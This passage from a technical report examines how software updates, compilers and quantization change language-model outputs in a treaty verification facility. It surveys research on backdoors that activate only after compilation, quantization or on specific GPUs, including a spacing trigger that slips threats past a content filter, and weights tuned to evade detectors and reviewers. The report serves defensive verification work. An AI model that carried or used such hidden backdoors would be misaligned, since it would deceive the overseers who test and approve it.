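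Even a backdoor in the source could have passed a check for memory safety, which does not cover what a program is supposed to do. A login program that accepts a secret second password can be memory-safe, and so can a framework that returns "no discrepancy" whenever a record contains a certain serial number. The Landlock typo broke no rule about memory either. To exclude such things, A and B would need a proof that the final binary does exactly what an agreed specification requires. This may be feasible for a decompression library, because its task is easy to define, but nobody has a comparable specification for the whole of PyTorch.

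Memory-safety proofs would still be worth having for the code that reads each side's electricity logs and inspection notes, because they would rule out the kind of flaw that A could blame on carelessness. A would then have to tamper with the build or write code that openly does something it shouldn't, and either would be much harder to pass off as a mistake.

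## How a routine update changes a model's outputs

An update made in good faith can change the model's answers even if both states have read its source code and their own builds of it have the same hash. This happens mainly because the new software may add the same numbers in a different order or round them at a different point. In a language model, the tiny difference can grow into a different answer.

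Hashing the weights can't reveal such a change. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a tool that also records the versions of selected software packages and compares them with the installed ones before it loads a model. Dhekne cautions that a new version may not affect the model, and that other factors can affect it while the versions stay the same. A and B would learn from such a tool that the software had changed, but they would still have to find out whether the change mattered.

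### Rounding and the order of additions

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it has to round most results. AI developers mostly use 16-bit formats because they save memory and time. A very common one, bf16, uses one bit for the number's sign, eight for its scale and seven for its digits. The leading binary digit is always 1 and doesn't need to be stored, so bf16 has eight significant binary digits, equivalent to less than three decimal digits.

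Neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1 apart between 128 and 256, and 2 apart between 256 and 512. The number 257 therefore doesn't exist in bf16. It lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. This makes the order of additions matter:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

When a language model multiplies matrices, each number in the result is a sum of products, often thousands of them. A GPU divides this sum among many small processors that work at the same time, then combines their partial sums. The sum can be divided in many sensible ways, and each can give a slightly different total. GPU routines often keep the running total in a 32-bit format, fp32, and round to 16 bits only at the end, which makes the differences smaller but does not remove them.

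### Where an update changes the arithmetic

The cuBLAS library chooses among several matrix multiplication algorithms by rules of thumb. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* (2026), the manual for release 13.3, describes some that split long sums into chunks, compute the chunks in parallel and then add the chunk totals. Summing 256, 1 and 1 this way in bf16 would give 258 if the two 1s shared a chunk, while adding the numbers one by one in that order would give 256. A new release may add algorithms or change the rules for choosing among them, which may change the result of every sum of a certain length.

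*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) points out that the version of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs, determines which libraries and routines a model uses. Years ago, a user on NVIDIA's forum described the effect of a version change in a thread titled *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*. The user wanted NVIDIA to put a warning at the top of its release notes, then found that the manual already had one.

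Frameworks make similar choices. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), as a program runs, the framework chooses among four routines for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each word to the ones before it. The routines add numbers in different orders, so their results may differ even for the same input. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing only the attention routine within one serving engine, the program that loads a model and handles requests, changed the generated text for 39 to 55% of prompts.

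Machine-learning compilers can also change the arithmetic when they merge several operations into one. They often do this so that the GPU doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory, but the merged operation may skip a rounding step. For example, if a program adds 1 to 256 and then subtracts 256, rounding to bf16 after each step, the result is 0. If the compiler keeps the intermediate result in fp32, which can represent 257, the result is 1. The merged version is more accurate, but A and B may have tested the model with the unmerged one.

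An update can also change the default for batching, which means processing several requests together. The number of requests in a batch determines the size of the matrices, and the library may use a different algorithm for a different size. The model's output for one record can therefore depend on how many other records the facility is processing at that moment, even when the software stays the same.

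Drivers can also affect a model's outputs. Duncan Riach, an NVIDIA engineer, spent months making the training of a driverless-car model repeat exactly from run to run. *Determinism in Deep Learning* (Riach, 2019) describes one remaining discrepancy that appeared at random places every few thousand steps. Switching to a newer type of GPU did not help, but the discrepancy disappeared after he updated his driver. He could only list possible causes, including a memory allocation error and the chip's clock speed.

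Replacing the whole serving engine is a bigger change. *Inference for Reasoning Models* cites a 2026 experiment by Pape and colleagues, who ran one model on five engines with the same weights, prompts, precision and hardware. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by 16.6 percentage points. The success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, varied by 8.9 points. Rounding caused only part of the variation, and some came from default settings that a user could correct.

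*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) separates these causes by comparing two test set-ups that use the same copy of a model in memory and differ only in the software wrapped around it. Any difference in their outputs must come from things like prompt handling and default settings. The experiment also includes Ollama, an engine that downloads its own converted copy of a model. If A and B approved such an engine, the hash in their treaty would no longer match the weights in use.

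### How one token redirects an answer

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model scores every possible token, turns the scores into probabilities, and adds the chosen token to the text. It then reads the whole text again to choose the next one. In greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so many users expect the same question to get the same answer every time.

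Rounding usually has no effect on this choice. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are z₁ and z₂, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂)).

Suppose that a different order of additions raises z₁ − z₂ by 0.1. If the first token's probability was 99%, it rises only to 99.1%, but if it was 50%, it rises to 52.5%. If it was just below 50%, the first token would overtake the second as the more likely one.

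In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this by asking four models questions from a general knowledge test, 50 times each, while varying the other questions in the batch. Token probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely changed, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 changed noticeably. The sizes of the shifts were nearly the same on three NVIDIA GPUs and on Huawei's Ascend 910, so A and B would not escape the problem by buying chips from another country. Models with 270 million and 12 billion parameters were also about equally affected.

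About 90% of the probabilities that Fu and colleagues examined varied by less than 0.01%. But rounding differences are more likely to change at least one token in a long answer. If an update changed one token in a thousand, a 100-token answer would have a 90% chance of staying the same, while a 5,000-token answer would have less than a 1% chance. Reasoning models are therefore the most exposed to these changes, because they write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

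Once one token changes, the model generates the rest of its answer from a different text, so everything after that token can differ. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two answers to the same question diverging. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so the first answer continued with "know" and the second with "have".

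Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, on problems in mathematics and programming. They used greedy decoding and ran every problem in 12 configurations:

- two types of NVIDIA GPU, the L40S and the A100
- two or four GPUs
- batches of 8, 16 or 32

They repeated all this in three number formats. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems in mathematics:

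| Format | Stored bits for the digits | Gap between neighbouring numbers just above 256 | Standard deviation of accuracy across configurations | Average standard deviation of answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 7 | 2 | 9.15 percentage points | 9,190 tokens |
| fp16 | 10 | 0.25 | 5.74 percentage points | 5,990 tokens |
| fp32 | 23 | 0.00003 | 0 | 0 |

The 12 scores had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, so the best and worst must have been at least 17 points apart. In bf16, the 12 answers diverged on all 30 problems, after about 46 tokens on average. They never diverged in fp32, but fp32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs.

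This is close to the worst case in the experiment. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy in bf16 had a standard deviation of only about 1 point. The two models that don't write out their reasoning also varied less on AIME'24, with standard deviations of less than 2 points in accuracy and about 120 to 210 tokens in length. Yuan and colleagues changed the hardware and the batch size but kept the software versions fixed, so they did not measure the effect of an update. But an update that reorders additions affects the model in the same way as the changes they tested.

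The two studies found different effects of batch size. When Fu and colleagues changed the other questions in the batch, larger batches made token probabilities vary more. When Yuan and colleagues compared different GPUs at each batch size, the probabilities tended to vary slightly less in larger batches. A and B could not use either result to pick a safe batch size, so they would have to fix a size and test the model at it.

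Averaging hides much of this variation. When Yuan and colleagues sampled tokens at random according to the models' probabilities and averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the standard deviation between configurations fell below 1 point for every model. That is reassuring for ranking models, but A and B care about individual records. After an update, the model might flag the same number of electricity logs as before and be right just as often, yet pass a log from state A that it used to flag.

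Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how sensitive an answer is to such effects. The facility could store the probabilities of "flag" and "pass" with each verdict and send close decisions to human inspectors. This would work well if the model gave its verdict immediately. But a reasoning model may give its final verdict a high probability even though the direction of its reasoning depended on a near tie between two words on the first page.

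### What PyTorch and NVIDIA promise

Suppliers of this software do not promise that results will stay the same after an update. PyTorch's developers, for example, do not guarantee completely reproducible results across releases, individual code changes or platforms. Users can set the framework to avoid operations known to vary from run to run, but this helps only within one release on one type of machine.

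NVIDIA makes a stronger promise for cuBLAS within a single version. The routines of a given release give the same bits on every run if the GPUs have the same architecture and the same number of processing units. The exceptions are programs that send several streams of work to the GPU at once and a mode that imitates 64-bit arithmetic with smaller numbers, though the manual describes settings that restore the guarantee. NVIDIA explicitly does not extend the guarantee across toolkit releases, because the implementation may change. It made a similar promise in *Odds and Ends*, part of the manual for an earlier version of its cuDNN library. Most routines of a given version would give the same bits on every run on GPUs of the same architecture, but none was guaranteed to do so across different architectures.

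In a 2019 talk, Riach said that exact repetition required the same number and architecture of GPUs and the same versions of the driver, CUDA, cuDNN and the framework. These conditions have changed little since then.

NVIDIA's *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* describes a recently added way of summing numbers that gives identical results on different GPUs. It sorts the numbers into groups by size so that the total doesn't depend on how a chip divides the work. This takes 20 to 30% longer on large inputs, and so far it covers only sums and similar operations, not the matrix multiplication and attention that a language model also needs.

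A and B can therefore expect a frozen stack to repeat its results exactly if they choose the right settings. Once they install an update, they can't hold the supplier to the old results. If a verdict then changed, the company in state A could truthfully say that its manual had warned of such changes, whatever the real cause.

### Anthropic's compiler bug

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude noticed that its answers were getting worse. Anthropic later explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that one cause was a bug in XLA, the machine-learning compiler it uses for TPUs, Google's AI chips.

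In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that Claude on TPUs occasionally left out the most probable token, even at the setting that should always choose it. They added a workaround. The cause turned out to be a mismatch in precision. Claude computed its token probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32, and a default setting lets the XLA compiler convert some operations to fp32 to make them faster. As a result, two steps that had to identify the same token as most probable could use different versions of the same number.

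Suppose, for example, that one step finds the highest token probability to be 0.4990 in fp32, and another step rounds the same probability to 0.4980 in bf16. If the program then keeps only tokens whose rounded probability is at least 0.4990, it discards the most probable token.

By 11 August 2025, the engineers had traced the problem to the compiler setting, which was working as intended. They rewrote the code that selects tokens and deployed the new version on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates). They also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

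The workaround had been hiding a more serious fault. To save time, Claude used an operation called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens but can make small errors among the least probable of them. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable token. The same code worked correctly on ordinary processors.

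The fault was very hard to isolate because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and undid the change for that model on 4 September. It undid the change for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems that fitted the same pattern. It could never reproduce the bug on Claude Sonnet 4, but undid the change there too as a precaution. The engineers then switched to an exact version of top-k, ran some further operations in fp32, and accepted a small loss of speed while they worked with the XLA team on a fix for the compiler.

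Two other faults made the complaints harder to explain. From 5 August, Anthropic sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, rising to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change on 29 August to how the company spread traffic among its servers. From 25 August, a wrong setting on some TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The three faults had different symptoms, on different platforms and at different rates, so the complaints seemed to have no single cause.

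Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tries them on a small group of users first. These checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so occasional wrong tokens did not lower its scores enough to stand out from normal variation. Privacy rules also prevented engineers from looking at most of the conversations in which users had seen the problem.

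### A similar fault in the shared facility

Anthropic received the first complaints in early August, opened an investigation late that month and undid the last of the changes in mid-September. The compiler bug was live on Haiku 3.5 for about ten days and on Opus 3 for more than two weeks. Anthropic took weeks to tell a compiler fault from ordinary noise, even though it had written the faulty service's code, could ask the compiler's developers for help and had no reason to suspect sabotage.

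A and B would be worse off than Anthropic was. Anthropic got its best clues from users who could see that an answer was bad. At the facility, nobody knows beforehand which records hide a violation, so a wrong "no discrepancy" looks the same as a right one. The records are also secret, and A may refuse to let B's engineers study the logs on which the model seems to have failed. Anthropic had much the same difficulty with its customers' conversations.

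Reviewing the update would probably not have helped either. The faulty operation was already in use before the August change, and a reviewer would have seen a more accurate way of selecting tokens and the removal of a workaround that no longer seemed necessary. To find the fault, A and B would have had to test the complete new stack with the facility's actual batch sizes and with debugging tools turned off.

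Such a test produces false alarms. If an update changes the attention routine and 39 to 55% of the texts change with it, reviewers of a 1,000-record test must explain about 400 to 550 altered answers. Comparing only the verdicts would shorten the list, but rounding would still be a possible excuse for each changed verdict, and an attacker could use the rounding differences to trigger a backdoor. A and B can rule out the excuse only by removing these differences, using methods that make a replayed computation match the original bit for bit.

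The two states could also use the kind of evidence that was most useful in Anthropic's case, a short program that gave the right result on an ordinary processor and the wrong one on a TPU. Either state can run such a program at home on a processor it trusts, without seeing any of the other's records. Such a program is hard to find because someone first has to suspect the right operation among thousands.

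Anthropic undid its change on Sonnet 4 without proof that the bug had occurred there. If A and B undid the update without such proof, they would also bring back the security flaws it had fixed. A state that knew how to exploit one of those flaws could therefore report strange answers from the model to get the old version reinstalled.

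## Backdoors that appear only after a model is compiled

Whoever supplies a model's weights can deliberately exploit the kind of rounding changes that an honest update causes by accident. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, prepared models that passed their tests but misbehaved after an unmodified machine-learning compiler translated them. In such an attack, the hash of the weights still matches, and the compiler has no fault for source review or diverse double-compiling to find.

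### Three standards of equivalence

Most of these experiments used image classifiers. A classifier gives every possible label a score and picks the label with the highest one. Write M(x) for the original model's scores on an input x, C(x) for the compiled model's scores, and argmax for the label with the highest score. Chen and colleagues define three standards that a compiler might meet:

| Standard | Condition |
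|---|---|
| Semantic equivalence | M(x) = C(x) for every possible input x |
| Decision equivalence | argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every possible input x |
| Observable decision equivalence | argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every x in a finite sample |

A compiled model is not exactly equivalent to the original because compilers rearrange arithmetic to save time. In one example, a tiny model computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0, which the compiler simplifies to 0.1x + 0.2 by combining the constants in advance. The two formulas are algebraically equal, but rounding can make their results differ in the last digits.

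Decision equivalence tolerates such differences as long as the label stays the same, but nobody can test every input. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels. A mathematical proof could cover them all at once, but it would have to account for how each piece of software rounds numbers. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how rounding can make a formally verified network fail, and suggests that each implementation has its own failing inputs.

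In practice, engineers check a sample of inputs. Chen and colleagues did this with three compilers: PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime. They ran three image models on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, with 100 random test pictures in each setting. Compiling always changed the scores. The largest change in each setting was between about 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶, but no label changed.

If compiling changed the label of 3% of ordinary pictures, a sample of 100 would still show no change about one time in twenty. A and B could easily test more inputs, but a random sample of any size is very unlikely to include an input that an attacker has chosen.

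### How honest rounding can switch on a backdoor

A difference of a millionth is normally far too small to change a label, so the attacker has to make the model magnify it. Many of the activation functions in neural networks output the amount by which a number exceeds a threshold, or zero if it falls below. Suppose the threshold is 1, and an early calculation gives 0.9999999 in the original model and 1.0000001 in the compiled one. The later layers then receive zero in the original model and a tiny positive number in the compiled one. An attacker can set the weights so that this happens only when the input contains the trigger, and train the later layers to respond to the tiny number with a label the attacker chose. The attacker needs a copy of the compiler to see how it rounds, but doesn't have to change the compiler.

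Chen and colleagues tried this on six image models with the three compilers and both kinds of hardware. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's label about as often as chance would (10% of the time for a model with ten labels). After compilation, it did so 96.6% to 100% of the time, and in most settings the rate was at or near 100%. On pictures without the trigger, the original and compiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time. The prepared models were up to three percentage points less accurate than clean ones, which a customer who had never seen the clean version would hardly notice.

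Four backdoor detectors, Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP, gave the prepared models much the same scores as clean ones, while an ordinary backdoor stood out clearly. But the researchers tested only uncompiled models, in which the hidden behaviour was inactive, so the results don't show how well the detectors would do on compiled ones. Some would be hard to use on compiled models. Neural Cleanse, for example, reconstructs the trigger by working backwards from a model's answers, which requires functions that compiled models usually lack.

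The attacker can also target a single compiler. One model, prepared for PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, gave the attacker's label 99.8% of the time there but only at chance level in the five other combinations of compiler and hardware. Other models were less selective, including one prepared for ONNX Runtime on a CPU, whose backdoor worked every time in all six combinations. B could therefore miss a backdoor if it tested the model with a different compiler from the one in the facility, though the test might still reveal it.

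### Labels that flip without an attacker

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, including Microsoft's ResNet-50, which had nearly 230 million downloads. They compiled each model without modifying it, then adjusted 100 ordinary pictures until the model's two highest scores were almost tied. For 31 of the models, they found a picture that the compiled version labelled differently from the original. They then replaced as many of that picture's pixels with random values as they could while the two labels still differed at least 80% of the time, and called the remaining pixels a natural trigger.

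The paper describes this as compilers unintentionally introducing backdoors, which seems too strong. A planted trigger is a small patch that works on almost any picture and always produces the label the attacker wants. The natural triggers took up a large part of a picture and only swapped two labels that were already nearly tied. They are more like the near tie between "know" and "have" that Yuan and colleagues observed than like a backdoor.

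State A might still look for an electricity log that the compiled model passes and the original flags. But B could catch it by also running the original model. A would do better to look for a log that both versions wrongly pass, which it can do without the compiler.

### Compilers that insert the backdoor themselves

An attacker who controls the compiler can add a backdoor to a model without changing its weights. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified the TVM compiler so that it added a backdoor to the models it compiled. The backdoor always worked when the trigger was present and never changed the output when it was absent. Because the backdoor was in neither the training data nor the weights, retraining the model before compiling it again would not have removed it.

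The trigger for text was a pattern in the spacing between repetitions of a word such as "and". In one demonstration, a filter for harmful content flagged a threat to blow up buses and trains, but passed a similar text with each "and" spaced to fit the pattern. The attacker can also make the pattern out of invisible characters. Someone who knew the kind of trigger but not the exact pattern would have about one chance in four million of guessing it, and the pattern doesn't occur in Wikipedia. An inspector could write the pattern into a site report without making the prose look odd.

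Clifford and colleagues conclude that some backdoors can be found reliably only at the stage where the attacker inserts them. They cite Thompson's lecture as a precedent and call for provenance records covering the data, model design, compiler and hardware. A and B can deal with this attack more easily than the one by Chen and colleagues, because the malicious part is ordinary code rather than billions of weights that nobody can review in the same way. Reviewers can look for the malicious code in the compiler's source. If it exists only in the compiler's binary, a rebuild or diverse double-compiling can expose it.

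### Quantization as a trigger

Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, for example 4 or 8 instead of 16, to save memory and time. It rounds the weights themselves, a much coarser change than adding numbers in a different order. Before Chen and colleagues published their attack, other researchers had prepared models that were harmless at full precision but harmful once quantized. *Mind the Gap* (2025) presents such an attack on the GGUF file format and describes the quantization process itself as the trigger.

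The user doesn't have to type anything unusual. *ReQOR* (2026) considers three things that such a model may start to do: insert content that the attacker chose, refuse harmless requests, or comply with harmful requests that the full-precision model refuses. A defender usually has no examples of the bad behaviour, so the defence in *ReQOR* runs the model on harmless inputs, observes how quantization changes its internal calculations, and repairs those changes.

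The attacker's knowledge of the customer's plans also matters. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts an outsider, who has to guess which quantization method people will use, with an insider at a supplier, who knows it in advance. The attack succeeds if testers examine only the full-precision model and the bad behaviour looks like an ordinary limitation. State A would count as an insider because both states have to agree on the method.

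A and B can counter this form of the attack simply by quantizing the model first, then testing, hashing and approving the quantized weights. But they should not expect quantization to remove a backdoor from a suspicious model, because *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) found that it either left an ordinary backdoor in place or ruined the model. It is harder to approve a compiled model permanently, because A and B have to recompile it whenever they update the compiler.

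### From image classifiers to language models

The image models in the main experiments were tiny by current standards, with at most about 21 million parameters. Chen and colleagues also tested two older text models, BERT and RoBERTa, and the trigger worked 99% of the time after compilation. One trigger was a bland disclaimer saying that the comment was only the writer's opinion. But both models were only sorting text into categories, which is much simpler than writing an answer.

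Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, extended the idea to seven language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their backdoor needs both a trigger word in the prompt and an optimised way of running the model. The models gave the attacker's answer to 85.1% of prompts containing the trigger when run with PyTorch's compiler, and to 95.4% with 8-bit quantization. Without compilation, the models still answered correctly about 89% of the time, so a tester who happened to use the trigger word would have seen roughly one wrong answer in nine.

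The attack was much weaker with CUDA Graphs, an optimisation that mainly changes how commands reach the GPU. It succeeded 61.7% of the time, but the trigger also caused wrong answers about 41% of the time when the optimisation was off. Moving the models prepared for PyTorch's compiler to vLLM, a widely used serving engine, reduced the attack's success rate from 85.1% to 55.3%.

These percentages are less impressive than they look. Every task had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The researchers compared the model's scores for the two answers instead of having it generate an answer, and they ran each setting only once, on 80 test examples.

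*FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a backdoor in models that generate text. The backdoor needs no trigger in the input and depends only on the platform, meaning the chip and its software. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write insecure code on NVIDIA's A100 and safe code on the newer H200. They used coding tasks on which models without the backdoor also make mistakes. The code had a vulnerability in 49.0% of cases on the A100 and 15.7% on the H200, compared with 11.8% before the malicious training. In a simpler test, a smaller model had to begin each answer with an invisible character that depended on the platform. It produced the right character 92 to 99% of the time, on chips that included Google's, Amazon's and Alibaba's.

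Language models are therefore vulnerable too, and their number formats may make the attack easier. The attack by Chen and colleagues worked better with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones, and Wang and colleagues had most success with quantization, which changes the arithmetic most. However, none of these experiments used a model with more than 8 billion parameters or one that reasoned for thousands of tokens before answering. Steering a long chain of reasoning towards a particular false verdict could be much harder than flipping a label.

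On the other hand, an attack on a language model would be harder to distinguish from harmless changes in output. Honest compilation changed none of the labels in the preliminary study by Chen and colleagues, so a changed label from an image classifier is suspicious. When a language model writes long answers, an honest change of attention routine can alter half of them, so even the weakest of the three standards can fail when nobody has cheated.

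### Higher precision and further training

Calculating in fp32 reduces accidental differences, and it also stopped one of these attacks. When Loose and colleagues ran their marked model entirely in fp32, the share of prompts with the right invisible character on both chips fell from 100% to below 1%. They did not test this defence against an attacker who had prepared for it.

Other results suggest that such an attacker could succeed. Chen and colleagues used fp32 by default. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) also used it for one set of experiments in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, in which they made image models label a chosen picture differently on different NVIDIA GPUs. They succeeded at least 94% of the time on average for nearly every type of GPU and model. An attacker who knows the format can still prepare the weights to magnify whatever differences remain.

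The attack failed completely only between a normal A100 and one divided up by virtualisation, which gave exactly the same bits for one type of model, ResNet. If two systems always agree to the last bit, the weights have no difference to magnify.

When Wang and colleagues tested higher precision, the compiled models still gave the attacker's answer 77.1% of the time. But the trigger also usually worked without compilation, so a test of the uncompiled model would have been more likely to reveal the backdoor.

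Fine-tuning, which here means a little further training on clean data, worked better. It reduced the success rate to 2% or less in Wang and colleagues' compiled models, and a single training step reduced it to 6% or less in Möller and colleagues' experiments. It was less effective in Chen and colleagues' tests, where the success rates were still 24%, 18% and 5% on three models for which chance would give about 10%, 10% and 1%. Fine-tuning also left natural triggers in all three models.

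Fine-tuning changes the weights, so A and B would both have to test and approve what amounts to a new model. They would also have to watch whoever did the training, since that party could plant another backdoor. Fine-tuning therefore makes most sense as a joint step before they first approve the weights.

Verifying the compiler would not solve the problem either. According to Chen and colleagues, the available methods cover a limited set of known transformations and check for logic errors. A difference in rounding is not a logic error, so these methods would not catch it.

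### A's weights and B's compiler

Suppose a company in state A trains the model and B supplies the compiler, so neither side controls both. A reads the compiler's source, rebuilds it and finds no sign of tampering. B tests the uncompiled model thoroughly and finds nothing wrong. The model could still contain a backdoor that starts to work when B's compiler translates it, even though nobody has tampered with the compiler.

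If B discovered this, A could claim that B's compiler had broken a sound model, and the clean test results would seem to support A. Odd numbers in a file of weights are much harder to interpret than a backdoor that copies itself through a compiler, which is obviously deliberate. The method of Wang and colleagues leaves a conspicuous repetition in one layer that B's experts could point to, though a careful attacker would try to disguise it.

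B could also hide something like ImpNet in the compiler, although A's checks might find it. Or it could look for records close to the model's decision boundary, then choose, from several legitimate ways of ordering the arithmetic, one that decides them in B's favour. Every line of such a compiler could be defensible, but none of these studies tested this approach.

It can help if A has to hand over the weights, and both sides record the hash, before B chooses a compiler and its settings. A must then prepare the weights for a compiler it doesn't know. This is the same idea as keeping the second compiler secret in diverse double-compiling. This ordering would not always work, because some of the prepared models worked with every compiler that Chen and colleagues tried.

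Later updates are less of a threat if A has no influence over them, because A can't adjust weights that are already fixed. But in the shared facility, a company in state A also supplies the GPU libraries. It could tune the weights to how a release planned for next year will round numbers. Everyone could review that release and find nothing malicious in it, and the backdoor would still start working when they installed it. No published experiment seems to have tried this with successive versions of the same software, though the model that responded to only one of six combinations shows that weights can be selective enough in principle.

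A and B should therefore repeat their tests on the compiled model after every update, using the facility's own GPUs and usual settings. This could expose a backdoor like the one in *FloatDoor*, which needs no special input and so affects ordinary test questions, but it would probably miss a backdoor that activates only on a trigger.

To catch that kind of backdoor, the facility could run every real record through both the compiled and the uncompiled model and compare the verdicts. When A used its trigger, the two versions should disagree. A could avoid this only with a backdoor that also works in the uncompiled model, where existing detectors have a better chance of finding it. The check would at least double the computing time. Harmless rounding differences would also cause some disagreements, and A and B would have to investigate each one.

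## Replaying computations to check an updated stack

If honest runs of the model always gave exactly the same bits, a property called bitwise determinism, A and B would have no harmless disagreements to investigate. They could then check the facility by replay, running a recorded computation again and comparing the result with the one the facility reported. They could replay last week's records on the same software to test whether the facility used the approved stack, or on an updated stack to test whether the update changed any results.

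### Repeating a run on one machine

According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt mainly because the number of requests in the batch varies. People often blame the many small processors in a GPU, which may finish their work in an unpredictable order, but this is only part of the explanation. The paper's example program multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and gets the same bits every time.

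Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found much the same with whole language models on rented NVIDIA GPUs. Without any special settings, the results were identical as long as the set-up and batch size stayed the same, even across A100s at two cloud companies. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference.

The exception was atomic addition, in which processors add their partial sums to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya traced the atomic additions to routines that unpack weights stored as small integers. For one model, switching to another routine for the same job made the results repeatable.

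Faulty hardware can also spoil a replay. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service in which operators lose a deposit if a replay contradicts their reported result. During testing, faulty memory made results vary until the developers turned on the GPUs' error correction. In their final experiment, 10,000 runs on two separate machines with H100 GPUs all matched.

### Fixing the order of additions

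Programmers can make results independent of batch size by rewriting the GPU's routines, or kernels, so that they always split a sum at the same places and add the parts in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab published such kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built them into SGLang, a serving engine, and added matching routines for attention. The developers ran the same prompts 50 times in changing batches. In one test, normal mode produced 18 different outputs and deterministic mode produced only one.

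These kernels are slower than ordinary ones because they don't adapt to the batch. When a batch is small, for example, an ordinary library may split a long sum into more pieces to use idle processors. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a way to keep the fast kernels. The engine generates text normally but regularly checks it against a replay with a fixed batch shape, and goes back if the two differ. Only requests that need determinism require the extra computation.

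### Recording the settings instead

Cankaya leaves the kernels unchanged and records everything that determines their order of additions:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how the software divides the model among GPUs
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes while the facility is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step. The facility also doesn't have to store the model's intermediate results, because a hash of the last layer's numbers at the end of a long text depends on nearly all of the computation before it. A replay only has to reproduce that hash.

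With these records, inspectors can use rounding as evidence. Using a different library version or adding an undeclared request to a batch would often change the last digits of the results. Kernels that give the same results at any batch size would hide the extra request, so Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require kernels whose results depend on whatever the inspectors want to check.

The record must also include the full text that the model reads. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model's standard prompt contains the current date. When the paper's tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of the answers differed between GPUs for that reason alone. A and B could easily mistake such a difference for tampering.

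### Agreement between different chips

A system can repeat its results exactly on one type of chip yet never reproduce them on another. When Alves and colleagues compared A100s with H100s, none of the results matched exactly, although the models' scores differed by only about 0.0000001. NVIDIA's libraries choose different kernels for the two chips, and the chips' tensor cores, which multiply matrices, round differently.

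Cooper and colleagues avoid both problems with a system called ReproFuse. It multiplies matrices using ordinary instructions whose rounding follows a published standard, rather than tensor cores, and adds numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices. They tested three models on four sets of questions, using A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. In ordinary bf16, between 31% and 100% of the answers in each test differed between at least two of the GPUs. With LayerCast, a method by Yuan and colleagues that stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in fp32, at most 0.51% differed. With ReproFuse, only one answer differed across all twelve tests. They traced that difference to the attention routine, which ReproFuse does not replace.

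Another approach is to imitate the GPU on an ordinary processor. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces every rounding step of four types of NVIDIA GPU. It includes a 4-gigabyte table of GPU results for one function. For a small language model, it exactly predicted all 71 million numbers checked in one attention block. It doesn't yet cover models that activate only some of their parts for each token, as most leading models do, or a few closed kernels that the H100 uses for short texts. *Hawkeye* (2026), by Badash, Boneh and colleagues, also reproduces the arithmetic of NVIDIA's tensor cores on ordinary processors.

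### The cost in speed

| Method | Reported speed | Compared with | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels, matrix multiplication only | About 20% slower | cuBLAS | Cooper and colleagues |
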